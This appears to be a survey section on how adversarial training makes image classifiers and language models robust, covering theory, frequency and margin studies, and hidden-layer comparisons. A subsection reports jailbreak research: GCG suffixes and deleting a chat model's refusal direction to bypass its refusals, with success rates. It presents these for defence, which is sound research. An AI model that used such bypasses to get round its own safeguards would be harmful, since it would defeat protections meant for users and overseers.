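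*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) bounds how quickly the direction of the weights approaches its limit. For ℓ2 attacks, the error after $T$ steps is $\tilde{O}(1/\sqrt{T})$ with adversarial training, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, and $O(1/\log T)$ with ordinary training. Both methods approach the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, so the theorem shows that adversarial training converges faster but not that it eventually reaches greater robustness.

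The gain in speed depends on how close ε is to $m$. In the proof, the part of the weight vector that points away from the best direction stays bounded, so the error falls only as fast as the whole vector grows. Under ordinary training, the vector's length grows like $\log T$. Under adversarial training, it grows at least roughly as fast as $\log T/(m-\epsilon)$, because longer weights also increase the effect of the attack, which keeps the loss high for longer. At a fixed budget, say ε = 0.9$m$, this improves the bound by a factor of ten but leaves it proportional to $1/\log T$. To get $1/\sqrt{T}$, Li and colleagues let ε approach $m$ as the planned number of steps increases, which requires knowing $m$ in advance.

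Ordinary training can also catch up with adversarial training. In *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out that gradient descent on clean data closes the gap to the largest margin at a rate of $1/T$ over $T$ steps if the steps are larger, and $1/T^2$ with momentum. The best rates they could prove for adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks were the same. So the large difference between the two methods in the earlier theorems comes mostly from using a constant step size, which makes ordinary training slow down as its loss approaches zero.

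For other norms, adversarial training changes the limit itself. Li and colleagues prove that the weights approach the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin on an enlarged data set, in which each training point becomes a ball of radius ε in the attacker's norm. In a simple example, the data are a point $z$ with label +1 and its mirror image $-z$ with label −1. One coordinate of $z$ is 1 and a hundred others are 0.3, which are roughly the average feature strengths in the data set of Tsipras and colleagues. Ordinary training gives weights proportional to $z$ and an ℓ∞ margin of 0.32. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its value minus ε, or zero if ε is larger than the value. At ε = 0.2, the strong coordinate has eight times the weight of each weak one, and the margin is 0.35. From ε = 0.3 upwards, only the strong coordinate has any weight,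 and the margin is 1.

This is a real gain in robustness, although the proved rate of convergence is only $O(\log n/\log t)$ for $n$ training points. The gain fits the margin explanation and feature suppression equally well, as in the earlier worked example.

Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the margin results to deep homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the logits by a power of that constant. They proved that the direction of the weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin on adversarial examples. Every maximum satisfies these conditions, but other points may too. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) contains a related theorem about ordinary training, in which each gradient method in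 a family increases the margin in its own norm. In both theorems, the margin is a logit margin relative to the size of the weights. In a deep network, this is not a distance in input space, so the theorems do not establish how far an input is from the nearest adversarial example.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved an exact link between adversarial training and smoothness in deep ReLU networks. Their theorem uses the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of all the logits with respect to all the pixels. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into many regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If every permitted perturbation of an image stays inside one region, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly $J\delta$. The largest change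 an attacker can cause is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|J\delta\|_q = \epsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q},$$

where $\|J\|_{p,q}$ is the operator norm of $J$, the largest change in the logits per unit of perturbation. Training against this attacker therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the operator norm at each training image. The steps of the attack also become the steps of the power method, a standard way to compute such a norm by multiplying a vector by $J$ and its transpose in turn.

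The theorem also assumes that the step size of PGD tends to infinity and that the attack maximises the distance between the logits before and after the perturbation. The usual attack instead maximises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the label. For some pairs of norms, such as an ℓ∞ budget with Euclidean distance between logits, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard, so the two procedures that the theorem equates may both fail to find the true maximum.

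Perturbations of realistic size cross many linear regions, so Roth and colleagues measured how far their CIFAR-10 networks depart from linearity. Adversarially trained networks stayed nearly linear across the full range of perturbations allowed in training, while ordinary networks did not. The theorem is therefore a good approximation once a network is smooth, but a poor one early in training.

Roth and colleagues also trained networks with the penalty instead of the usual attack. At equal accuracy on unaltered images, these networks were as robust to a ten-step attack as adversarially trained ones. A penalty on the weight matrices, which limits the Jacobian everywhere and not just near the data, barely improved robustness. The matching robustness is limited evidence for the smoothness explanation, because the version of the penalty they found more stable compares the logits of an image with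 those of a perturbed copy, which is close to adversarial training with a different loss.

### Purifying features

A linear classifier can only give new weights to features it already has. In Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, the classifier is a network with one hidden layer, which learns its own features in the form of its neurons' weight vectors. Each input is a sum of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary, plus noise:

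$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The $d$ columns of $M$ are the patterns, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. About $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, with magnitudes between $1/\sqrt{k}$ and 1. The label is the sign of $w^*\cdot z$, and the entries of $w^*$ all have similar magnitudes.

The noise ξ may have a larger norm than the signal. A linear classifier then fails even without an attack, because it adds up the noise from all $d$ patterns. A hidden neuron can do better by responding to one pattern and outputting zero unless its response passes a threshold. The threshold would also block small attacks if the neuron responded only to its own pattern, but ordinary training doesn't quite produce such neurons.

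At the random start, some neurons happen to align a little better with one pattern than with any other. Gradient descent amplifies this lead until the pattern dominates the neuron. Then the loss begins to fall, and each step also adds a trace of every other pattern, because each pattern has some correlation with the label. Up to scaling, a typical neuron for pattern $j$ ends up as

$$w_i \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\neq j} w^*_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

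Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, with about 28 active in any one input, and ignore constant factors. The neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and about 0.0028 on each of the others. Nearly all the other patterns are absent from an ordinary input, and the mixture typically changes the neuron's response by about 0.003. An attack that moves every pattern by 0.01 in the harmful direction has a length of 1, similar to the input's, but changes the response by 0.28. Much shorter attacks can make the network misclassify an input because they shift all the neurons together.

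The theorem for ordinary training shows that the network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but almost none of them under attack. This holds even with unlimited data, a penalty on large weights and extremely long training, so overfitting cannot be the cause. The successful perturbation depends only on the label and the data distribution, which would explain why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for.

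Adversarial training then continues from these weights, and the dense mixtures now raise the loss. If the attack takes a single gradient step, the trained network resists every ℓ2 perturbation within the budget on almost all new inputs, including those the attack would never produce. The squared length of the total change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of the squared length of the weights. A similar theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks when the dictionary meets an extra condition. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot be robust on this kind of data, even when it is noiseless and linearly separable, because they cannot zero out weak signals.

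This differs from feature suppression as Ilyas and colleagues describe it, because the network keeps its old features and removes a small contamination from each, without learning new ones. The result also bears on superposition. The model has as many dimensions as patterns, and all the patterns are perpendicular, so the network has room to keep its features apart. The features still interfere, which shows that a shortage of dimensions is not the only possible cause of interference.

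In the proof, Allen-Zhu and Li raise the thresholds on a fixed schedule instead of letting the network learn them, though they say the analysis extends to learned thresholds under some kinds of noise. They also tested the prediction about weights on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-34 with over 80% accuracy and no robustness reached over 42% robust accuracy after adversarial training, though it lost some ordinary accuracy, and most neurons stayed close to their earlier weights. But adversarial training started from those earlier weights, which makes some similarity likely whatever the mechanism. They chose this starting point because two separately trained networks are hard to compare neuron by neuron.

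### Choosing between strong and weak features

In Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, adversarial training does change which features the network prefers. An input consists of $P$ patches, like the small squares of an image that a convolutional network processes one at a time. Each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$, and all these features are perpendicular. A patch contains one of them plus noise:

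$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad\text{or}\quad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p.$$

The robust feature is much stronger than the budget, so an attacker cannot erase it. The non-robust feature is weak enough to erase but appears in many more patches. Li and Li give the example of a cat, whose ears (robust) take up a few patches and whose fur texture (non-robust) fills many. The strengths satisfy $\sum\alpha_p^3 \ll \sum\beta_p^3$, where each sum covers the patches with the corresponding feature.

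The network has one hidden layer of filters, which it applies to every patch before adding up the results for each class. A network that uses only the $v$ features can bring the ordinary loss close to zero, and so can one that uses only the $u$ features. The loss therefore doesn't determine which one training finds, and Li and Li had to study the path that the weights take. During training, each filter for class $i$ has approximately the form $A u_i + B v_i$. They use a smoothed ReLU that behaves like a cubic near zero, so in the early stages of ordinary training the coefficients grow by

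$$\Delta A \propto A^2\sum\alpha_p^3, \qquad \Delta B \propto B^2\sum\beta_p^3.$$

With this kind of growth, a head start is a large advantage. In their simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen have a non-robust feature of strength 1, which makes the sums 8 and 15. If $A$ and $B$ start equal, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ begins to grow rapidly. The network then classifies its training data correctly, the gradients vanish, and $A$ stops growing. The first theorem is that ordinary training ends in this state, with accurate predictions that fail under attack. The attacker fools the network by replacing $v_y$ with the non-robust feature of another class.

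Adversarial training multiplies each term in the two sums by $(1-s)^3$, where $s$ is the share of the feature that the attack removes. Li and Li's attack takes one step along the gradient, with a length that depends on the gradient's size. At first the weights and gradients are tiny, so the attack does almost nothing and $B$ grows as before. Once $B$ is large enough, the attack can erase the non-robust feature completely, so $s$ reaches 1 and $B$ stops growing. The attack can remove at most $\epsilon/\alpha_p$ of the robust feature. In the simulation, where ε = 1.2, the factor for that feature is therefore at least $0.4^3 = 0.064$, so $A$ keeps growing slowly and eventually overtakes $B$. Robust accuracy stays at zero until around epoch 150 and then begins to rise.

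So the network doesn't unlearn the non-robust feature, since $B$ stays roughly constant while $A$ grows larger than it. The order of events also depends on the attack. PGD with sign steps moves pixels by a full step however small the gradient is, so it would interfere with $B$ from the beginning.

The second theorem states that the final network withstands every permitted ℓ∞ perturbation on almost all new inputs. Li and Li's assumptions do not seem to support this. Their example of a robust solution is a network that uses only the robust features. An attacker can add the robust feature of a wrong class, at strength ε, to every patch. With the simulation's numbers, that gives the wrong class about $16\times1.2 = 19.2$ units of evidence, compared with at most 2 for the correct class. The attack used in training only lowers the correct class's score, so it does not include this perturbation.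 This problem does not affect the account of how $A$ overtakes $B$.

Li and Li also looked for the same pattern in real images, using a ResNet-18 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Because nobody can directly label the robust features of a photograph, they constructed a second image for each original that produces nearly the same internal representation in an already trained network. They used an ordinarily trained network to make a "non-robust" version of each data set and an adversarially trained network to make a "robust" version. They then trained new networks and tracked accuracy on both versions. On all three data sets, ordinary training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust version, while adversarial training limited this improvement and raised accuracy on the robust version.

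The test is partly circular because it defines "robust" as whatever an adversarially trained network represents. It shows that networks trained by the same method rely on similar patterns, and that these patterns differ between the two methods. The proof depends on the patterns being strong and sparse in one case and weak and dense in the other, which the test doesn't show.

### When the alternating game does not settle

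Adversarial training resembles a game in which attacker and defender take turns. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) shows that if each player responds as well as possible to the other's last move, the game may never settle on robust features. The defender in this result is a linear classifier with a hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. The features are independent given the label, and a feature counts as non-robust if its mean is no larger than the attacker's budget.

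Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.3 in favour of the label, the budget is 0.6, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker shifts the mean to −0.3, so the feature now favours the wrong label. When the defender retrains on the shifted data, the new weight cannot be positive. If it is negative, the attacker instead shifts the mean to 0.9, and the next weight cannot be negative. With enough non-robust features and a large enough regularisation parameter, the weights keep oscillating and never converge. In a simulation on synthetic data, a classifier trained this way had perfect accuracy on unaltered data and zero robust accuracy.

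The game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all the non-robust features. Balcan and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the attacker moves each non-robust feature by its mean. The feature then favours neither class, so the defender gains nothing by giving it positive or negative weight. They also prove that a defender who minimises the worst-case loss directly, using the formula for the best attack on a linear classifier, reaches zero weight on these features.

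Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practise it is closer to this direct minimisation, because the weights are updated by only one small step before the attacker recomputes the perturbations. The failure applies to a defender who trains to completion on a fixed set of adversarial examples. Together with the exponential worst case of Charles and colleagues, this failure suggests that an explanation of adversarial training has to include how often the attack is recomputed, as well as the attacked images.

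### Where the proofs conflict

Each of these proofs uses a model that already includes the quantity meant to explain robustness. Linear classifiers have no curvature or hidden features, so a theorem about them almost has to be about margins and weights. Roth and colleagues rule out curvature by confining the attack to one linear region. Li and Li give every class one feature that the attacker can erase and one that it cannot. The theorems show that a given change can produce robustness under particular assumptions, but not which assumptions best describe a network trained on photographs.

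The proofs are more decisive against claims that something is necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li's network becomes robust without discarding a feature, and before adversarial training it was fragile without overfitting or superposition. None of the proofs involves flat minima, which Walter and colleagues treat in a separate guarantee. Robustness requires wide margins by definition, so no proof could show that they are unnecessary.

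The two feature proofs also lead to conflicting predictions about real networks. If purification is the main mechanism, an ordinary network and its adversarially trained counterpart should have nearly parallel weight vectors that differ by many small components. If adversarial training instead switches the network from weak features to strong ones, the main directions of its filters should be nearly perpendicular to those of the ordinary network. A network could also do both, for example by purifying its early layers and switching features in later ones, but models with a single hidden layer cannot represent this combination.

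## How adversarial training changes a network

The proofs apply to simple models. To find out what adversarial training changes in a network trained on real photographs or text, researchers train one copy normally and another adversarially, then compare the two. Most comparisons use image classifiers, though a few recent ones use language models.

### Margins by direction

An image's margin is its distance from the nearest misclassified point, whatever direction that point lies in. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the distance separately for different kinds of direction. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns are gradual changes of brightness across the image, and high-frequency patterns alternate from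 pixel to pixel. A group of patterns with similar frequencies spans a subspace $S$ of all possible perturbations, and the margin in that subspace is

$$d_S(x) = \min_{\delta\in S}\|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{such that } x+\delta \text{ changes the prediction}.$$

They estimated it by restricting DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, to the chosen subspace. The attack can miss a smaller perturbation, so the estimates may be too high.

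They compared pairs of networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After ordinary training, the MNIST and ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while the CIFAR-10 network's margins were more even. Adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 2 (MNIST), 1 (CIFAR-10) and 3 (ImageNet) widened the margins on all three data sets, most at high frequencies. This is odd because the ordinary ImageNet network's high-frequency margins were already much larger than the training budget.

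The largest increase need not contribute most to robustness. For a linear classifier, the margin in a subspace is $|w\cdot x|/\|P_S w\|_2$, where $P_S w$ is the part of the weight vector that lies in $S$. If perpendicular subspaces $S_1, S_2, \dots$ together cover the whole space, the overall margin $d$ therefore satisfies

$$\frac{1}{d^2} = \sum_j \frac{1}{d_{S_j}^2}.$$

With a low-frequency margin of 1 and a high-frequency margin of 10, the overall margin is 0.995. Raising the high-frequency margin to 100 increases it only to about 1, while doubling the low-frequency margin instead increases it to 1.96. If both margins start at 1, as may be roughly true on CIFAR-10, a very large increase in either one raises the overall margin from 0.71 to about 1. Deep networks follow this formula only approximately, but it suggests that the high-frequency change matters more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

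Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network has small margins only in directions where its training data contain features that help separate the classes. To test this, they swapped the low and high frequencies of every image in MNIST and ImageNet. The margins of networks trained on the swapped images largely swapped too, so the pattern doesn't come from the architecture alone. They also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10. A network trained on these filtered images had very large high-frequency margins and classified 89.67% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.03% for a network trained on the original images. The network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of filtered images correctly, so it had been using the high-frequency content.

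A synthetic example shows how a small shift in the training data could change which features a network uses. Each point has two useful coordinates and 98 coordinates of noise. The first useful coordinate is $+\epsilon$ for one class and $-\epsilon$ for the other. Along the second, the classes alternate every 10 units, so a boundary halfway between them leaves a margin of 5. Networks trained with $\epsilon$ below 0.2 used almost only the alternating pattern. When $\epsilon$ was above 0.5, they switched abruptly to the first coordinate, where the typical margin is at most about $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is just above 0.5, an attacker who can move each point by $\epsilon$ could remove the difference between the classes in the first coordinate. The network would then have to learn the alternating pattern, whose margin is nearly ten times as large.

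Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think adversarial training works by hiding features from the network. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training had hardly any high-frequency content, yet the high-frequency margins grew most. They conclude that perturbations in one set of directions can make a network insensitive in others. A simpler possible explanation is that training deters the network from relying on fragile high-frequency patterns. If the network began to depend on one, the next attack could exploit it, and the weight update would then push against it. After that, high frequencies would be of little use in an attack, which may be why they were so rare in the perturbations.

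The measured margins also don't show whether the network has stopped using a feature or now responds to it only above a threshold.

### Sensitivity to noise, fog and colour

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured average sensitivity instead of the nearest error. They added one wave pattern at a time, always with the same ℓ2 norm, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded how often each network misclassified them. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. With random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained network.

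The same trade-off appears with more familiar kinds of damage to an image. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with mainly high-frequency damage, from 70.4% to 81.8% for speckle noise and from 56.8% to 80.2% for blur like that of frosted glass. It lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 72.6% in simulated fog, which changes mainly low frequencies. Accuracy on undamaged images also fell, from 96.3% to 87.3%.

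Yin and colleagues found a similar shift in a network trained with random Gaussian noise, so the shift isn't specific to adversarial training. A preference for low frequencies also isn't enough to make a network robust. Several defences that used JPEG compression to remove high frequencies failed, and Yin and colleagues explain that an attacker can look for adversarial examples among the low frequencies instead. PGD perturbations against their adversarially trained network did have most of their energy at low frequencies, while those against the ordinary network were spread across the spectrum.

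Frequency also fails to predict some results. Training a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog lowered its accuracy in the most severe simulated fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on the data set and architecture as well as the training method. The margin measurements differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which fits that finding.

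Carletti and colleagues found a related dependence on colour. They replaced every pixel of a test image with the image's average colour, which is its lowest-frequency component. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 8.0% of these single-colour images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing, while a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2 classified 17.6% correctly. On ImageNet, adding a coloured border five pixels wide, which covered less than 9% of the image, reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than twice as much as that of ordinary ones. The border changes the image much more than the perturbation budget allows, so this result doesn't contradict the networks' robustness, but it does show that their robustness is narrow.

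### Inside the hidden layers

A feature map in a convolutional network is a grid that records how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. Carletti and colleagues compared these maps in networks trained at several perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks had more maps that were active at 95% or more of their positions for every image in the data set. A ReLU unit that is always active passes its input through unchanged, so this part of the network behaves linearly. The robust networks also had more near-duplicate maps, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Carletti and colleagues compare this duplication to error-correcting codes, which repeat information to protect it from noise, but also suggest that it leaves the network with less capacity for complex patterns.

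In their most informative experiment, they froze all but the last layer of an adversarially trained network and retrained that layer, a linear classifier, on unaltered images. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with 20 steps of PGD at the same ℓ2 budget as in training.

| Budget (ℓ2) | Unaltered images, original last layer | Unaltered images, retrained | Under attack, original last layer | Under attack, retrained |
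|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% | 88.78% | 68.30% | 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% | 82.53% | 51.44% | 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% | 72.23% | 33.38% | 20.36% |
| 3 | 59.25% | 67.69% | 22.85% | 8.71% |
| 4 | 46.54% | 56.48% | 16.26% | 4.87% |

At a budget of 3, the new last layer gained more than eight points of ordinary accuracy and lost over 60% of the robust accuracy. The frozen layers must therefore still have carried useful but fragile information that the original last layer had mostly ignored. These networks suppressed that information partly through how the last layer weighted its inputs. At a budget of 0.5, either little such information was left to recover or the original last layer was already using it.

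Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, used an unusual architecture, the deep linearly gated network, in which an attack is easier to trace. A ReLU unit both determines whether a signal passes and carries that signal, while a deep linearly gated network splits these functions between two subnetworks. The first is purely linear. It receives the image and sets the gates, each of which opens on one side of a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of images. The second computes the prediction from the open gates, so an attacker can change the prediction only by changing the gates.

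Rao and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In networks with fully connected layers, images typically lay further from the hyperplanes after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and attacks flipped fewer gates. This seems to fit a margin explanation applied to each gate, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The distances reported are Euclidean, but an ℓ∞ attack flips a gate when the budget exceeds the ℓ∞ distance. The two MNIST networks also differed greatly in accuracy on unaltered images, with 97.7% after ordinary training and 66.4% after adversarial training.

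The convolutional networks make a fairer comparison, since their accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits was similar, at 98.4% for the ordinary network and 97.5% for the adversarially trained one. Under attack, their accuracy was 0.05% and 78.9%. For the digits 0 and 1, the attack raised the overlap between the two classes' sets of open gates from 59.7% to 78.1% in the ordinary network, but only from 66.2% to 70.2% in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network separated the two classes less before the attack, and its advantage was that the attack changed the overlap less.

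### Representations that are easier to read

Adversarially trained image classifiers also tend to have gradients that look more meaningful to people, as Tsipras and colleagues reported. Rao and colleagues searched for inputs that would open the gates typical of a given class, and the resulting images looked more like the class if the network was adversarially trained. Yin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make gradients clearer by favouring low frequencies, as tools for visualising features often do to make images easier to recognise. If so, clearer gradients need not mean that the network has learned features closer to those people use.

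In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied attributions, which assign each pixel a share of the credit for a prediction. When convolutional networks were trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against ℓ∞ attacks, most of the credit was concentrated on fewer pixels than after ordinary training, often with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In one-layer models, this happens because adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak features, and an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights makes attributions almost as sparse. The same penalty worked much less well in the deeper networks at equal accuracy, so sparse weights don't seem to explain their sparser attributions. Sparseness also doesn't show that an explanation is correct or that people understand it better.

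Ren and colleagues' measure concerns pairs of pixels. If $v(T)$ is the network's output when it receives only the pixels in $T$, with the others set to average values, two pixels $i$ and $j$ interact in the context of other pixels $T$ by

$$v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

The interaction is zero if the two pixels contribute independently. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), averages over small contexts describe simple, usually local patterns, and averages over large contexts describe complex ones. Attacks on ordinary networks mainly disrupted the complex interactions. Adversarial training made these harder to disrupt and made the simple interactions more specific to individual classes. Ren and colleagues argue that the second change causes the first, because an attacker cannot easily construct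 the features of a bicycle from local patterns found only in birds. They also dispute the common view that robust networks rely on an object's overall shape, and think local shapes matter more. Adversarial training changed both kinds of interaction together, so the comparison supports their description of the differences better than their causal claim.

### Comparisons in language models

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker cannot change a token slightly, as they can a pixel. Researchers instead often perturb a language model's embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) or its activations in later layers.

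*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) makes the most carefully matched comparison. It starts from one checkpoint of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and continues training it with and without ten-step attacks on the embeddings. Both copies received the same billion tokens in the same order. An attack raised the loss by 1.64 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of cross-entropy) in the ordinary copy and by 0.36 in the most robust copy. On a grammatical test that requires naming the right one of two people, they still scored 99.6% and 99.4%, respectively, but the robust copy did worse on a test of comparing years.

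Elimadi then looked for the connections inside each model that produce its answers on the naming test. The method keeps the most important connections and gives all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. To recover 95% of the model's performance, the ordinary copy needed 16,000 of its 32,491 connections, while the robust copy needed 2,000. At 85% both needed 1,000, and at 70% the ordinary copy needed about half as many as the robust one. So whether the robust copy's computation is smaller depends on how much performance must be recovered. However, a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into separate features, found 26% fewer active features in the robust copy. These results concern embedding attacks, and many perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type.

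In chat models meant to refuse harmful requests, activations differ between harmful and harmless requests mainly along one direction, called the refusal direction or refusal feature. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four methods of tricking models into compliance all shifted activations against this direction. When they restored the feature's usual value during attacks, the attacks almost stopped working. They then fine-tuned three models to refuse harmful requests while often removing the feature from the activations, so the models had to learn to refuse without it. As a control, they fine-tuned on the same requests with the feature left in.

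The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The GCG attack uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request. In the columns marked "feature removed", the attacker deleted the refusal feature directly.

| Model | Control: GCG | Control: feature removed | Embedding attacks in training: GCG | Embedding attacks in training: feature removed | Feature removed in training: GCG | Feature removed in training: feature removed |
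|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.3% | 50.8% | 11.8% | 36.5% | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5% | 70.0% | 19.9% | 67.2% | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 54.7% | 44.2% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 11.6% | 18.8% |

Training without the refusal feature made all three models much less dependent on it. Training with embedding attacks protected them about as well against GCG, even though it left Gemma more dependent on the feature than the control. Reducing a model's dependence on this fragile direction is therefore only one way to resist GCG.

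Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared the original model with one trained on embedding attacks and one trained on attacks against its fourth layer, which they call latent adversarial training. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they measured how much of the variance in activation differences lay along each main direction. The first direction accounted for 49% in the original model, 44% after training on embedding attacks and 54% after latent adversarial training. The second accounted for about 5% in the first two models and 20% in the third.

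When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the original still refused 20% of requests, the embedding-trained model 38% and the latent-trained model 17%. Latent training, which changed the representation most, gave no protection against this attack. The direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective for attacking the other two. Latent training may have made refusal easier to locate, and so easier to remove. All three were versions of a single model, and the original had none of the extra fine-tuning that the other two received, so some of the differences may come from that fine-tuning rather than from the attacks used in training.

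These studies show that adversarial training can reorganise a language model internally, but they don't measure margins or smoothness in a way that allows direct comparison with image classifiers. The evidence for most of the changes in this section comes from images, much of it from CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

### Several explanations for the same change

The margin, smoothness and feature explanations can all account for the wider high-frequency margins on CIFAR-10, as they can for the linear classifier. The fall in curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues emphasise could cause the wider margins, or the change in features could cause both. More accurate measurements of any of these properties in the same pair of networks would not show which came first.

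Changing a finished network helps only a little in distinguishing the three explanations. Carletti and colleagues retrained only the last layer, but that changed the decision boundary, the gradients and the weight on each feature together. The experiment shows where part of the robustness was located, but all three explanations can account for its loss.

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, which complicates the comparison. In the margin measurements by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 93.0% on these images and the adversarially trained one 82.9%. For ImageNet, the scores were 76.2% and 57.9%. A greater reliance on average colour, for instance, might appear in any less accurate network. An ordinary network with the same lower accuracy would be a useful control.

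Before-and-after comparisons are better at ruling out strong claims about what robustness requires. Carletti and colleagues recovered some fragile information from the hidden layers of networks that were still partly robust, so a network doesn't have to erase all of it. Gemma resisted GCG without depending less on its refusal feature, which shows that language models don't need that change to resist the attack.

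## Correlations across many trained models

Comparing one ordinary network with one adversarially trained network can't isolate the cause of robustness, because the two differ in too many ways. Training many networks with different recipes helps, because margins, smoothness and flatness then vary more independently. Researchers can measure these properties in every network and check which of them correlate with robustness.

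### Smoothness in ten networks

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) studies local Lipschitzness, a form of input smoothness. A network has a local Lipschitz constant of $L$ at an image if perturbing the image by any distance $d$ within a set radius changes each output by at most $Ld$.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that a classifier can be smooth, robust and accurate at once if the classes lie far enough apart. The proof assumes that images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. Each class gets a score equal to the input's distance from the nearest image of that class, divided by $r$, and the classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. The correct class starts at 0 and every other class at 2 or more. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the prediction stays the same.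 In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is almost seven times 0.031, the most that an attack is usually allowed to change each pixel value. The proof also assumes that the location of every class is already known, so it doesn't show that training can find such a classifier.

Yang and colleagues then estimated how smooth real networks are. For each test image $x_i$, they searched within the budget for the perturbed copy $x_i'$ that changes the outputs $f$ most for its distance, and averaged the results:

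$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}.$$

They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, two with smoothness penalties, and seven with adversarial training or a close variant. One variant, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on the difference between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. The table shows four of the ten networks, with their robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

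| Training | Lipschitz constant | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 25.26% | 21.32% | 3.94 |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 93.45% | 43.51% | 49.94 |
| TRADES, strongest penalty | 13.05 | 91.23% | 48.58% | 42.65 |

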